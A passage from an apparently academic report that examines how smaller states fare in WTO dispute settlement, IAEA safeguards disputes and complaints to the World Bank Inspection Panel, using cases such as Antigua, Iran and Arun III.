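The USTR page still lists the dispute as pending. In December 2023, according to Antigua News (2023), the United States said it was prepared to work on a genuine solution, while St Vincent and the Grenadines, speaking for the African, Caribbean and Pacific states, said American non-compliance undermined the system. Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) reports that Antigua's government saw hope of a settlement beginning to fade.

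Weak retaliation doesn't explain every failure to comply. Howse points out that the European Commission went many years without complying in disputes over bananas and hormones, despite retaliation by the winners. Van den Bossche considers the overall compliance record excellent. If he is right, most losing states comply for reasons other than the size of the threatened retaliation, such as wanting others to comply when they win. That helps smaller complainants, but they still depend on how the loser sees its own interests.

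### Who complains and who wins

Figures on cases that went ahead leave out states that had a grievance but never complained. The economist Chad Bown's statistical study of early WTO disputes, "Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement" (2005), also covered affected exporters that stayed out. He found that an exporting country was less likely to take part if it was poor, had little power to retaliate, or relied on the respondent for aid. The finding about aid is especially important for smaller states, because a legal right to complain doesn't protect them from losing that aid.

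The political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt compared dispute results under GATT and the WTO in a 2003 article on developing countries. Complainants generally won more concessions under the WTO, but rich ones gained considerably more from the change than poor ones. They thought this was largely because poor countries lacked the legal capacity to get a good settlement before a panel ruled. A stronger court can therefore help all complainants and still widen the gap between countries with the legal capacity to use it well and those without. Both studies cover the procedure's early years, and governments may have learned a good deal about using it since.

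The UN's least-developed countries have filed almost no WTO complaints. For many years Bangladesh was the only one to have filed any, with a 2004 complaint about Indian anti-dumping duties on its batteries. India dropped the duties and the two countries settled without a panel ruling, so a count of panel rulings would leave out this win over a much larger neighbour.

African countries have also brought few cases. Kaushik and Mann note in *Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System* that Egypt, Ghana and Nigeria have never filed a complaint and that South Africa filed its first only in 2024. This is partly because of a shortage of specialists. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva is meant to fill that gap by giving developing countries subsidised legal help. It has assisted in WTO disputes 73 times, but only for Asian and Latin American countries.

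Cheap lawyers are evidently not enough to get some smaller states to bring cases. Kaushik and Mann suggest that some governments prefer conciliation, and that the trade at stake may be too small to justify a case. The Centre's 73 cases show demand for its help, but not how many complaints would have gone ahead without it. WTO members have discussed making the procedure more accessible, including by reimbursing litigation costs, but they still disagree widely.

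### How the veto came back

The WTO's founders removed the losing party's power to veto a ruling, but they required consensus to appoint Appellate Body judges, so any WTO member can block an appointment. The United States began doing so in 2016. By 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had only one judge left, and it needs three to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

The United States complained that the Appellate Body was adding to members' obligations, treating its own rulings as binding precedent, deciding questions it did not need to decide and missing its 90-day deadline. The administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama had already raised most of these points. The underlying problem was serious, because trade negotiations had stalled and members could not in practice change the rules to correct a ruling they thought mistaken. In October 2019 a draft decision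 prepared under David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, addressed many of the American objections. It would have confirmed, for instance, that rulings do not create precedent and that only the parties can extend the deadline, but the United States would not agree to it.

Without an Appellate Body, a losing state can once again veto a panel report, by appealing it. The members may not adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and nobody can now decide the appeal. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Of the 29 panel reports issued between 11 December 2019 and September 2023, losing states had appealed 20 into the void and the members had adopted only five, according to Van den Bossche. In the other four cases the parties had yet to decide whether to appeal. A further American appeal in February 2026 brings the total to at least 21.

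Members also brought fewer new disputes, with 39 in 2018 but only five in 2020, nine in 2021, seven in 2022 and four in the first eight months of 2023. Comparing these years with 2018 exaggerates the fall because that year was unusually busy, but the average since 1995 had still been between 21 and 22 a year. Howse, writing in 2023, was more optimistic. He saw a steady stream of new cases and found that panels still followed the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. Both accounts can be true, since panels may continue to reason well even if fewer members think the procedure is worth using.

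The American appeal of February 2026 concerned the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that gave clean-energy projects extra tax credits if they used enough American steel and components. China complained in March 2024. The United States did not deny that the credits broke WTO rules and relied entirely on the public-morals defence, which had nearly succeeded against Antigua. The panel examined the law's design and what American officials had said about it, and on 30 January 2026 it found that the law's purpose was economic. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

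*Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concludes that members can enforce the ban on such local-content rules only against states too weak to keep breaking them. This slightly overstates the law, because a small state can appeal into the void just as easily as a large one. In practice, though, the European Union and Brazil have passed laws that let them retaliate when an opponent does this, and the United Kingdom has a similar power. A small state that appealed into the void against one of them would risk real losses, whereas the same law passed by Antigua would not deter anyone.

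The possibility of an appeal into the void also affects negotiations after a ruling. In April 2023 a panel found in favour of Chinese Taipei, Taiwan's name at the WTO, in a dispute over Indian tariffs on technology goods. The two sides have since asked nine times to postpone the decision on adopting the report, most recently until 27 October 2026. Chinese Taipei is still bargaining with India, which could make the ruling useless by appealing.

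WTO ministers promised in 2022 to restore a fully working system by 2024. Many governments at their March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, called dispute settlement the central issue, but the conference failed. On 21 April, for the 96th time, the United States blocked a proposal to fill the seven vacancies, although 130 members supported it. Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO* that American officials doubted whether even a reformed system would be viable. Brazil has proposed a more modest start, a political promise not to appeal into the void. This would not require appointing judges, but it would achieve little unless the United States made the promise too.

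### The interim appeal arrangement

Some WTO members have agreed not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body in disputes with one another. Under their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in April 2020, three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear any appeal instead. Their award binds the parties without a vote of the WTO's members, so the loser cannot block it. The arrangement uses an existing article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets the parties to a dispute agree on arbitration.

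Kanth's list from April 2026 has 34 participants, counting the European Union as one. They include China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, as well as small economies such as Iceland and Montenegro. Three more small economies, Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova, joined in March 2026. Benin is the only African participant. The United States, India and Antigua are not on the list.

Arbitrators have decided only two cases under the MPIA, according to Kaushik and Mann. One was a European Union complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries, and the other was between the European Union and China. Neither tested whether a smaller state could win a complaint against a larger one. In a third case, about medicines, the European Union and Turkey, which is not an MPIA participant, arbitrated an appeal under the same WTO article that the MPIA uses. Participants had notified the WTO that the MPIA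 would apply in eight more disputes, which ended without an appeal. Some of those may be successes, since a losing state has more reason to settle if it can't block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, but others lapsed.

Critics disagree about whether the MPIA is a good model. Howse thinks the arbitrators in the Colombian case handled one point better than the Appellate Body had, by giving more weight to the judgement of national authorities. Others see the same overreach that the United States objected to. For smaller states, the larger problem is that participation is voluntary. Even if Antigua joined, it would have no appeal that binds the United States. A large participant that expects to lose important cases can also leave by notifying the other WTO members.

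### How the procedure does on the five tests

The WTO's rules give smaller states good legal access to dispute settlement. Antigua didn't need allies or a majority to bring its complaint, and the United States could delay the panel by only a month. In practice, cost and fear of losing aid still deter some states from complaining, so the right is most useful to middle-sized economies with experienced lawyers and enough trade at stake.

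The legal standard is probably the strongest part of WTO dispute settlement. The United States was judged against a promise in its own list of commitments, and in the Inflation Reduction Act case the panel did not simply accept the US explanation of why it had passed the law. The rules may still be unfair, but they gave a small complainant a definite basis for its argument.

WTO dispute settlement served smaller states well until the Appellate Body stopped functioning. Both the panels and the Appellate Body ruled against the largest members. But Van den Bossche says the United States used the reappointment process in ways that affected the independence of Appellate Body members. Arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) are a reasonable replacement, but only when both sides of a dispute have joined.

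In practice, smaller states gain much less from the procedure than its rulings suggest. Antigua won at every stage up to retaliation and still has neither access to the market nor any compensation, while Bangladesh got what it wanted through a settlement. The loser's willingness to comply seems to have mattered more than anything the winner could do. On the republican view, a small winner therefore had influence over a large loser but not control.

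The procedure fails the security test because one member lawfully disabled the appeal stage, using a veto that the rules had always given it, and 130 others have been unable to restore it. If Antigua brought its case today, the United States could appeal the panel's report, nobody would hear the appeal, and Antigua would have no binding ruling. Smaller states have sometimes won against larger ones at the WTO, but since December 2019 they have needed the loser's consent to make a panel's ruling binding, either in advance through the MPIA or after the panel has reported.

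## What can a state do when the IAEA's inspectors or Board find against it?

A state that contests a nuclear safeguards finding is arguing with the IAEA itself, rather than with another government in front of a panel, as Antigua did at the WTO. The IAEA's staff gather the evidence, and its Board decides what the evidence shows. The state can object in several ways, including binding arbitration. But arbitration doesn't cover the finding a state has most reason to fear, which is that the IAEA can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons.

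### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

North Korea's case shows the usual path from an inspectors' finding to the Security Council. In 1992 inspectors checked North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material, and their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The Director General, Hans Blix, asked for more information and for access to two further sites. On 25 February 1993 the Board called this access "essential and urgent", but North Korea refused. On 1 April the Board found that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, and reported the country to the Security Council.

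The IAEA's Statute makes these steps almost automatic on paper, but in practice they leave a lot of room for judgement. Fisher and Mayhew point out in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* that the Statute never defines non-compliance. People have long disagreed about how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance, and about whether the Director General may hold back an inspector's report.

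The Board also chooses when to tell the Security Council. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited more than four months to report it. After a similar finding in June 2025, it waited almost fifteen months. Such a delay gives the state time to bargain, much as suspending the decision during an appeal would, but the Board can end the delay at any meeting.

A state under investigation may have no seat when the Board votes on its case, because the Board has only 35 members. The General Conference elects 22 of them, and the other 13 are the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Five of the elected seats go to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, one to South East Asia and the Pacific, and one to the Far East. The remaining two elected seats rotate among some of these regions.

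Most Board decisions need a majority of the members voting, and abstentions do not count. The Board found against Syria in 2011 with seventeen votes, fewer than half its members. No member has a veto, so Russia and China could not block the resolutions against Iran.

### What a state can demand under its agreement

Iran's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the Agency's model agreement. It requires inspectors to avoid undue interference in the running of facilities, ask only for the minimum information they need, and protect industrial secrets. Iran can refuse a particular inspector, and the Agency must then propose another. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

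These limits give Iran specific grounds for complaint. If inspectors demand a plant's full design documents and Iran thinks a summary would be enough, it can consult the Agency under Article 20 or take the question to the Board under Article 21. Fisher and Mayhew report that negotiators thought the state's right to join the Board's discussion was the most important part of Article 21, because it allowed states without a Board seat to take part. However, the article does not give the state a vote, set a deadline for the Board's decision, or require the Board to explain it.

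If talks fail, either side can go to arbitration under Article 22. At least two of the three arbitrators must agree on any decision, so the Agency's appointee cannot block a result alone. The tribunal decides its own procedure. A state could, for example, ask it to rule on the demand for design documents or on a bill for extra work that the Agency had agreed to pay for.

Iran's agreement, like the model, excludes from arbitration a finding under Article 19 that the Agency cannot rule out a diversion, and anything the Board does because of that finding. If the state thinks the Board did not first give it a fair chance to offer reassurance, it can complain only to the Board.

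### Why the exception matters

An Article 19 finding is very hard to disprove because it can be correct even if the state is innocent. The inspectors might lack evidence because the state hid something or because its records are poor. Fisher and Mayhew (c. 2022) add that an active war zone may be too dangerous to inspect, so they think inability to verify would be too broad a definition of non-compliance.

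During negotiations on the model agreement, the secretariat proposed that arbitrators should not hear disputes about possible diversion. The member states agreed, because they did not want arbitration to weaken the Agency's power to judge non-compliance. A suspected weapons programme could advance a long way during arbitration, and some of the evidence might be too sensitive to show the arbitrators.

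Arbitration need not have delayed the Board. Article 18 already allows it to demand urgent action while a dispute is pending, and the negotiators could have let it act on a finding at once and had arbitrators review the finding afterwards. This would have given an innocent state a way to clear its name, though it would not have solved the problem of sensitive evidence, and governments might still have disliked letting three arbitrators overrule 35 states on a question of nuclear weapons.

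The exception may also not cover every finding of non-compliance. It mentions only findings under Article 19, whereas the Board's September 2005 finding against Iran relied on the Statute's non-compliance provision, Article XII.C. Iran could therefore have argued that this finding was open to arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew, however, think no state reported to the Security Council could have used arbitration, because in every case the Agency was unable to verify that there had been no diversion. No tribunal had settled the point when they wrote, because neither the IAEA nor any state had started an arbitration under a safeguards agreement.

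Their explanation is mostly political. A state that went to arbitration and lost might look petulant and find the Board less sympathetic next time. If the Agency lost, its credibility would suffer, and other states might bring weak cases of their own. Private talks have usually worked well enough for both sides. This explanation is plausible, but one would expect to hear the same thing if states were afraid to use the procedure.

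Another possible route is Article XVII of the Statute, which refers unsettled disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice unless the parties choose another method. A state cannot sue the IAEA there, but it might conceivably sue another member for pressuring IAEA staff, which all members promise in the Statute not to do. Even if the state won, the judgment would not bind the Board.

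The Board and the General Conference can also each ask the Court for an advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly authorised them to do so in 1957, but neither ever has. A smaller state would have a better chance of getting a request approved in the General Conference, where every member has a vote and a simple majority is normally enough.

### The contested cases

By 2022 the Board had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The table shows the votes in the most contested cases. It also includes South Korea's case, which the Board did not refer.

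| State | Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | Unable to verify non-diversion; report to the Council | 28 | 2 | 4 | The Council asked North Korea to comply |
| South Korea | 26 November 2004 | Serious concern, but no finding of non-compliance | No vote | No vote | No vote | No report to the Council |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | The Board delayed its report |
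| Iran | 4 February 2006 | Report to the Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | The Council made demands, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | Non-compliance; report to the Council | 17 | 6 | 11 | The Council took no action |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Israel attacked Iran the next day |
| Iran | 9 September 2026 | Report to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | The Council heard the Director General in October |

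South Korea told the IAEA in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s, without declaring either activity. The Board's chair concluded that this was a matter of serious concern. But the Board took no further action, because the amounts were small and South Korea had cooperated and was correcting the failures.

Iran had also enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the Agency, as the Board noted in November 2003. The Board then waited nearly two years before finding Iran in non-compliance, while three European governments tried to negotiate limits on its programme. Iran had hidden its activities for much longer than South Korea and was building an industrial-scale enrichment plant, so the Board had good reasons to treat it more severely.

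Syria's case began after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007. The inspectors had to work out what the destroyed building had been, and Syria refused some of their requests for access. The Board eventually reported Syria to the Security Council for failing to declare a reactor. Syria's most useful protection was that Russia and China opposed the resolution and could veto any action in the Council.

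### Iran since June 2025

The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, which the Agency had investigated for years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The main dispute is now over Iran's refusal to let inspectors return to the bombed sites and its failure to account for its enriched uranium. According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the attacks. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the Agency's measure.

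In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining stock and let inspectors verify it. Iran called the resolution politicised and provocative, according to its state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative*, 2026). In September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

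Iran told the Board that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" because of the strikes. Iran, Russia and China also argued that the resolution had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president said the country would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

The Director General, Rafael Grossi, took the dispute to the Security Council in October, where he called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). His report of 13 November was somewhat more conciliatory. He acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.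 But he still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

At the Board's meeting that month, Iran, China and Russia said full verification could resume only after the attacks had ended and Iran had credible assurances against new ones, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that inspectors had long been ready to return and no technical obstacle remained. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

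Iran's argument that the sites were unsafe was strong just after the bombing but is less convincing seventeen months later. It also doesn't explain why Iran has not said where the uranium is, which it could do by letter. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA24, describes another reason for Iran's silence, a fear that the United States could use the inspectors' information to choose new targets. The agreement allows the Agency to give the Board some specific information about its inspections, and the United States is on the Board.

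This looks like a dispute arbitrators could help with. The agreement allows the Agency to share only as much as it needs to do its job, so Iran could ask a tribunal to decide how much that is. The request would concern the Agency's duty of confidentiality, and Iran could argue that the exception for Board findings does not apply. Even if it won, it would still have to declare its uranium.

Iran has instead made its legal case in public. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board's Flawed Resolutions* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna wrote on social media that the Board had abused its procedures and made findings that were "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. A court could examine that claim properly, but Iran has no court where it can bring it against the Agency.

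Iran could also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would end its safeguards agreement. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that bills to withdraw are already registered in Iran's parliament, which says it will pass them quickly if the leadership decides to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, between the Board's two resolutions, and suspended it in June after talks with the United States. Threatening to withdraw mainly helps a state whose nuclear programme frightens others. A country with one research reactor would gain very little from it.

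### Does the Board treat similar states alike?

Iran and its supporters accuse the Agency of double standards, but some of the most detailed criticism comes from a former official, Tariq Rauf, who joined the IAEA in 2002 as head of verification and security policy in the Director General's office. Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, says powerful members have pressured the staff and other governments. For example, he says one government recalled and dismissed its ambassador, who was chairing the Board, after the country's delegation abstained on a safeguards resolution. He also says pressure stopped a draft resolution that would have found a state in non-compliance.

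Rauf doesn't name the countries, so these stories are hard to check. But he says several ambassadors came to his own office after receiving threats to their careers over a different vote. He also strongly supports the Agency, and thought it deserved another Nobel Peace Prize, so he has no obvious reason to discredit it.

In its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the IAEA promised that its staff would use consistent and non-discriminatory procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the IAEA had "no double or triple standards", but he was talking about attacks on nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2026). Neither statement addresses Rauf's main complaint, which is about the Board. He has full confidence in the staff, but says the governors generally come from foreign ministries and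 bring their countries' disputes with them.

The Board also has a reasonable defence. Fisher and Mayhew say that it has not reported some violations to the Security Council, apparently because the state quickly explained them, cooperated well, or had done something that worried few members. This explains much of the difference between how the Board treated South Korea and Iran, but not how it treated Romania. In 1992 a new Romanian government asked for a special inspection because it suspected that the previous regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. The Board reported Romania to the Security Council "for information purposes", and did the same with Libya in 2004 after Libya gave up its weapons programme. It could have treated South Korea the same way a few months later, without asking for any punishment.

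The treaty itself creates a deeper inequality, because it requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept inspections under voluntary agreements with a narrower scope, so they can vote on findings that the Board is very unlikely to make about them. In republican terms, they share a power over other states without being subject to it themselves.

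### How members contested a new inspection method

States have had more success challenging the Agency's general methods than its findings about them. Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly checked each facility separately to see whether its material matched the state's declaration. This approach missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Agency then began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole, which it later called the "State-level concept".

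Under this concept, staff consider how a particular state might acquire material for a weapon, then concentrate inspections where they would be most useful. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore get different inspections. If the Agency is confident that a country has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, for example, it might inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. This saves money, but a country that gets more inspections than its neighbour may suspect a political motive.

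Russia challenged the concept in 2012, soon after the secretariat announced plans to extend it to all states. Other states shared some of its concerns. They feared that the staff would judge countries subjectively, wanted to know what information would count, and asked why the secretariat could proceed without the Board's approval. The General Conference asked the Director General to explain.

He produced an eleven-page report in August 2013. Members still had questions, so he promised a second report, invited written comments from every member, and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. The second report was about sixty pages long. In it, he listed the factors that staff could take into account and promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. He also promised consultation with each state on inspections there. The Board took note of the report in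 September 2014, and later General Conference resolutions have repeated its assurances.

Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the challenge went too far, because some states used it to attack the Agency's authority to look for undeclared material. They claimed that the Agency could do so only in states that had signed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Rockwood replies that the model agreement covers all nuclear material, and that its negotiators rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state had reported. The Board had also confirmed this authority in several cases between 1991 and 1993.

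Her legal argument is convincing, although she had spent years defending the Agency's position as its lawyer. An arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice could have given a more authoritative answer, but nobody asked for one, and members settled for explanations and promises.

Those promises were still useful, because a government can now quote the Agency's own words if inspectors appear to single it out. But the 53 states already under the new approach stayed under it throughout the dispute, and the Board never had to vote on whether to stop it. Russia also backed the challenge, and a small state raising the same objections alone might not have won the same promises.

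### How the safeguards system does on the five tests

A state can start consultations, a Board discussion or an arbitration without anyone's permission. When it complains about an inspector's demands, it can rely on a fairly detailed agreement. The standard is much vaguer when the Board considers non-compliance, because neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines the term, and the Board's past decisions don't establish a clear rule.

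The forum is the weakest part, because a state that has lost the Board's trust gets no independent hearing. The Board makes findings based on reports from a Director General whom it appoints and controls, and then hears the state's objections itself. Still, the Board relies on technical work by professional inspectors, and a cooperative state has a decent chance of settling a problem before it becomes a finding, as South Korea did. We can't tell how often that happens, because successful private talks leave little public trace.

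An objection to the Board does not suspend anything, and the Board does not have to change its mind. The dispute over the State-level concept produced useful assurances, but the members who raised it could influence the Agency, not control it. Only arbitration gives a state a decision that the Agency must obey.

Arbitration is also unusually secure, because the Agency cannot remove the arbitration clause from a state's agreement without that state's consent, and no powerful member can keep the tribunal empty, as the United States has done with the WTO's Appellate Body. A powerful member could still punish a state in other ways for going to arbitration. Even if a state won a binding decision that the inspectors had asked for too much, the Board could still find that the Agency could not rule out diversion without the missing information, and no tribunal could review that finding.

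## Whom does the World Bank Inspection Panel serve, and what can it change?

When a state objects to a finding by the IAEA's Board, the Board usually hears the objection itself. The World Bank, by contrast, has a standing Inspection Panel of outside investigators who examine the Bank's own conduct. But borrowing governments cannot complain to the Panel, even though the projects are usually their own and they may lose the loan if a complaint succeeds.

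### Why the Bank created the Panel

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam, on the Narmada river, and the dam's canals. The project would displace well over 100,000 people, many of them from tribal communities, and a protest movement called Narmada Bachao Andolan formed to oppose it. In 1992 an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, concluded that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. The Bank's board voted to continue anyway. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993, and the board created the Panel that September.

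Dustin Schäfer, a campaigner who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Panel, calls it "a political concession extracted by communities" in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026). Donors also had a large part in creating it. Members of the US Congress threatened to withhold money from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries unless the Bank became more accountable. Borrowing governments had not asked for the Panel. So from the start it served both people harmed by the Bank's projects and legislators in rich countries who wanted to know how the Bank was spending their countries' money.

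### From complaint to action plan

A complaint to the Panel goes through these steps:

1. Two or more affected people file a complaint. They must already have raised the problem with the Bank's staff.
2. The Bank's management replies, normally within 21 working days. It may deny the breach or promise to correct it.
3. The Panel checks that the complaint is eligible and recommends for or against an investigation.
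4. The Executive Directors decide whether to authorise the investigation.
5. The Dispute Resolution Service, a separate office that began work in 2021, then has 30 working days to offer mediation between the complainants and the borrower. If both accept, they have a year to agree, or 18 months at most. If they fail, the case goes back to the Panel.
6. The Panel investigates and reports its findings to the Executive Directors.
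7. Management draws up an action plan, agrees it with the borrower and submits it to the Executive Directors for approval.

If a Bank policy requires staff to make sure that villagers are consulted before a dam floods their land, the Panel can find that staff failed to do so, but not that the flooding was unjust or that the government broke national law.

The Panel also cannot order anyone to put things right. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), written by outside experts whom the boards had engaged, notes that the Panel does not make recommendations, unlike its counterparts at other development banks. The Panel also has only limited power to check whether management has carried out an action plan. Because the borrower has to agree to the plan, villagers who distrust their government may depend on that government's consent for a remedy.

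Communities' complaints can remain unresolved even after the Panel finds fault, as happened with a road project in the Santa Cruz region of Bolivia. The Panel registered the complaint in January 2023 and, after investigating, found that harms linked to the road stemmed from management's failure to follow the Bank's policies, according to the Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*. In March 2026 management was still carrying out its action plan, and the affected communities still report having received no redress. The Center campaigns for stronger accountability, so it is not a neutral source. But the task force also interviewed a complainant who was frustrated that the plan following a Panel investigation had not resolved the communities' most important concerns.

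By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, and 52 of the complaints came from Africa, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). In its first 25 years it investigated roughly a quarter of the complaints it received. The task force found that many of the Panel's findings had led management to act, and that several had changed how the Bank manages environmental and social risks. But such action can be anything from new training to compensation, so we can't tell from this how many people got their land or income back.

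The Panel had only ten open cases in the 2026 financial year, and it receives few complaints relative to the size of the Bank's lending. Good projects may explain some of this, but borrowers do not have to tell people that the Panel exists, and people affected by a project may not know that the Bank is funding it. The Panel's members see it as a last resort and fear that simpler rules would bring a flood of cases. The task force disagreed, partly because the Bank's staff already handle hundreds of complaints a year through a separate grievance service, which many complainants seem willing to use.

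### Arun III

The Panel's first case concerned Arun III, a hydroelectric dam that Nepal's government wanted. The plan was for a 201-megawatt plant in a remote valley in eastern Nepal, with an access road more than 100 kilometres long. It would have cost about $1 billion, roughly the government's yearly budget. In October 1994 Nepali campaigners filed a complaint, partly on behalf of people in the valley. They argued that the Bank had not properly considered smaller plants, which Nepali companies could build, and that it had neglected its policies on resettlement, Indigenous peoples and the environment.

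The Executive Directors authorised an investigation in February 1995, and the Panel reported in June that the Bank had not fully complied with several of these policies. In August the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew its support for the dam. The Panel's report was probably only one of his reasons. He had asked for a separate review of the project, and there were serious doubts about whether Nepal could afford and manage such a large project.

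A few complainants with very little power had helped to stop a billion-dollar project. Nepal's elected government lost its largest planned investment and had no comparable way to object. It could not ask the Panel to examine whether the Bank had treated Nepal fairly, and it shared an Executive Director on the board with several other countries.

Supporters of the dam argue that Nepal was worse off without it, pointing to the long power cuts of the following decades, which at their worst lasted most of the day. Opponents reply that Nepal went on to build smaller plants more cheaply, and that a cost overrun at Arun III could have crippled the budget. An Indian state company has since started building a much larger dam on the same river. On Pettit's account, a state's claim against outside control rests on the claims of its citizens, but here the citizens disagreed. The people in the valley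 had good reason to want a say over a project that would change their lives, and so did Nepalis elsewhere who had no electricity.

### How borrowers resisted

Other governments learned to block or limit investigations before they began. In 1997 the Panel recommended an investigation of Itaparica, a resettlement project in Brazil. Shortly before the Executive Directors voted, Brazil presented a plan to spend about $290 million on the resettled families, and the directors declined to authorise the investigation. That year India also opposed an investigation of power plants at Singrauli, and the directors restricted the Panel to studying the case from Washington.

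These governments had a reasonable grievance. The Panel formally investigates the Bank, but the evidence is in the borrowing country, and a finding that Bank staff supervised a resettlement badly is hard to separate from a finding that the government carried it out badly. Brazil's money may also have helped the families sooner than a Panel report would have. But if a government can end an inquiry by promising to do better, nobody outside the government and the Bank can easily check whether it keeps the promise.

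In 1999 the Executive Directors agreed to authorise investigations the Panel recommended without judging the merits of the complaint, unless they doubted that it met the technical eligibility conditions. This made it much harder for a borrower to block a case, though the borrower could still refuse the Panel's visits.

China then found another way to escape the Bank's conditions. The Bank had agreed to help it move about 58,000 poor farmers to land in Qinghai province, where Tibetan and Mongol herders lived. The Panel's report in 2000 was highly critical of the Bank, and some of the largest shareholders wanted more studies before the Bank paid out any money. China withdrew its request but kept the project, saying it would use its own money. Nepal could not have paid for Arun III itself, so a procedure that treats all borrowers alike can still constrain the poorest ones most.

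Resistance to the Panel has continued less openly. Schäfer says that management and several member states never fully accepted it. The task force reports that management has recently challenged the Panel's reading of its mandate, for example when the Panel accepted a complaint about cross-border harm. The Executive Directors have the right to tell the Panel how to interpret its mandate, and have done so.

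### The Cambodia microfinance dispute

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has had its own complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), since 1999. The CAO has stronger formal powers than the Panel. It can start investigations with less involvement from the board, recommend remedies and monitor whether the IFC delivers them. In June 2026, however, the IFC's board, which consists largely of the same directors as the Bank's, rejected a CAO finding for the first time.

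The case began in 2022, when two Cambodian organisations complained on behalf of 18 people who had borrowed from small-loan companies financed by the IFC. The IFC had invested over $400 million in such lenders, according to The World's *World Bank rejects its own watchdog’s findings* (2026). CAO found that the lenders had pressed borrowers to sell farmland, take children out of school or borrow more to repay their debts. It concluded that the IFC had broken its own policy by failing to check the lenders properly. One family that The World interviewed had borrowed about $37,000 from four IFC-funded lenders and earned about $750 a year.

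The IFC's management said it had taken significant steps against aggressive lending, but that the investigation was outside CAO's remit because the policies CAO relied on did not apply to microfinance. The board sided with management, according to ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists. It recognised "no policy noncompliance" but approved a plan to address the harms to the 18 complainants (IFC, 2026). The IFC would hire someone to help them renegotiate their loans and would help them use Cambodia's own complaint services. It also promised to support a financial ombudsman there.

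CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the statement. The board then told CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. The notice from CAO (2026) lists ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The board also told CAO to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help without an investigation.

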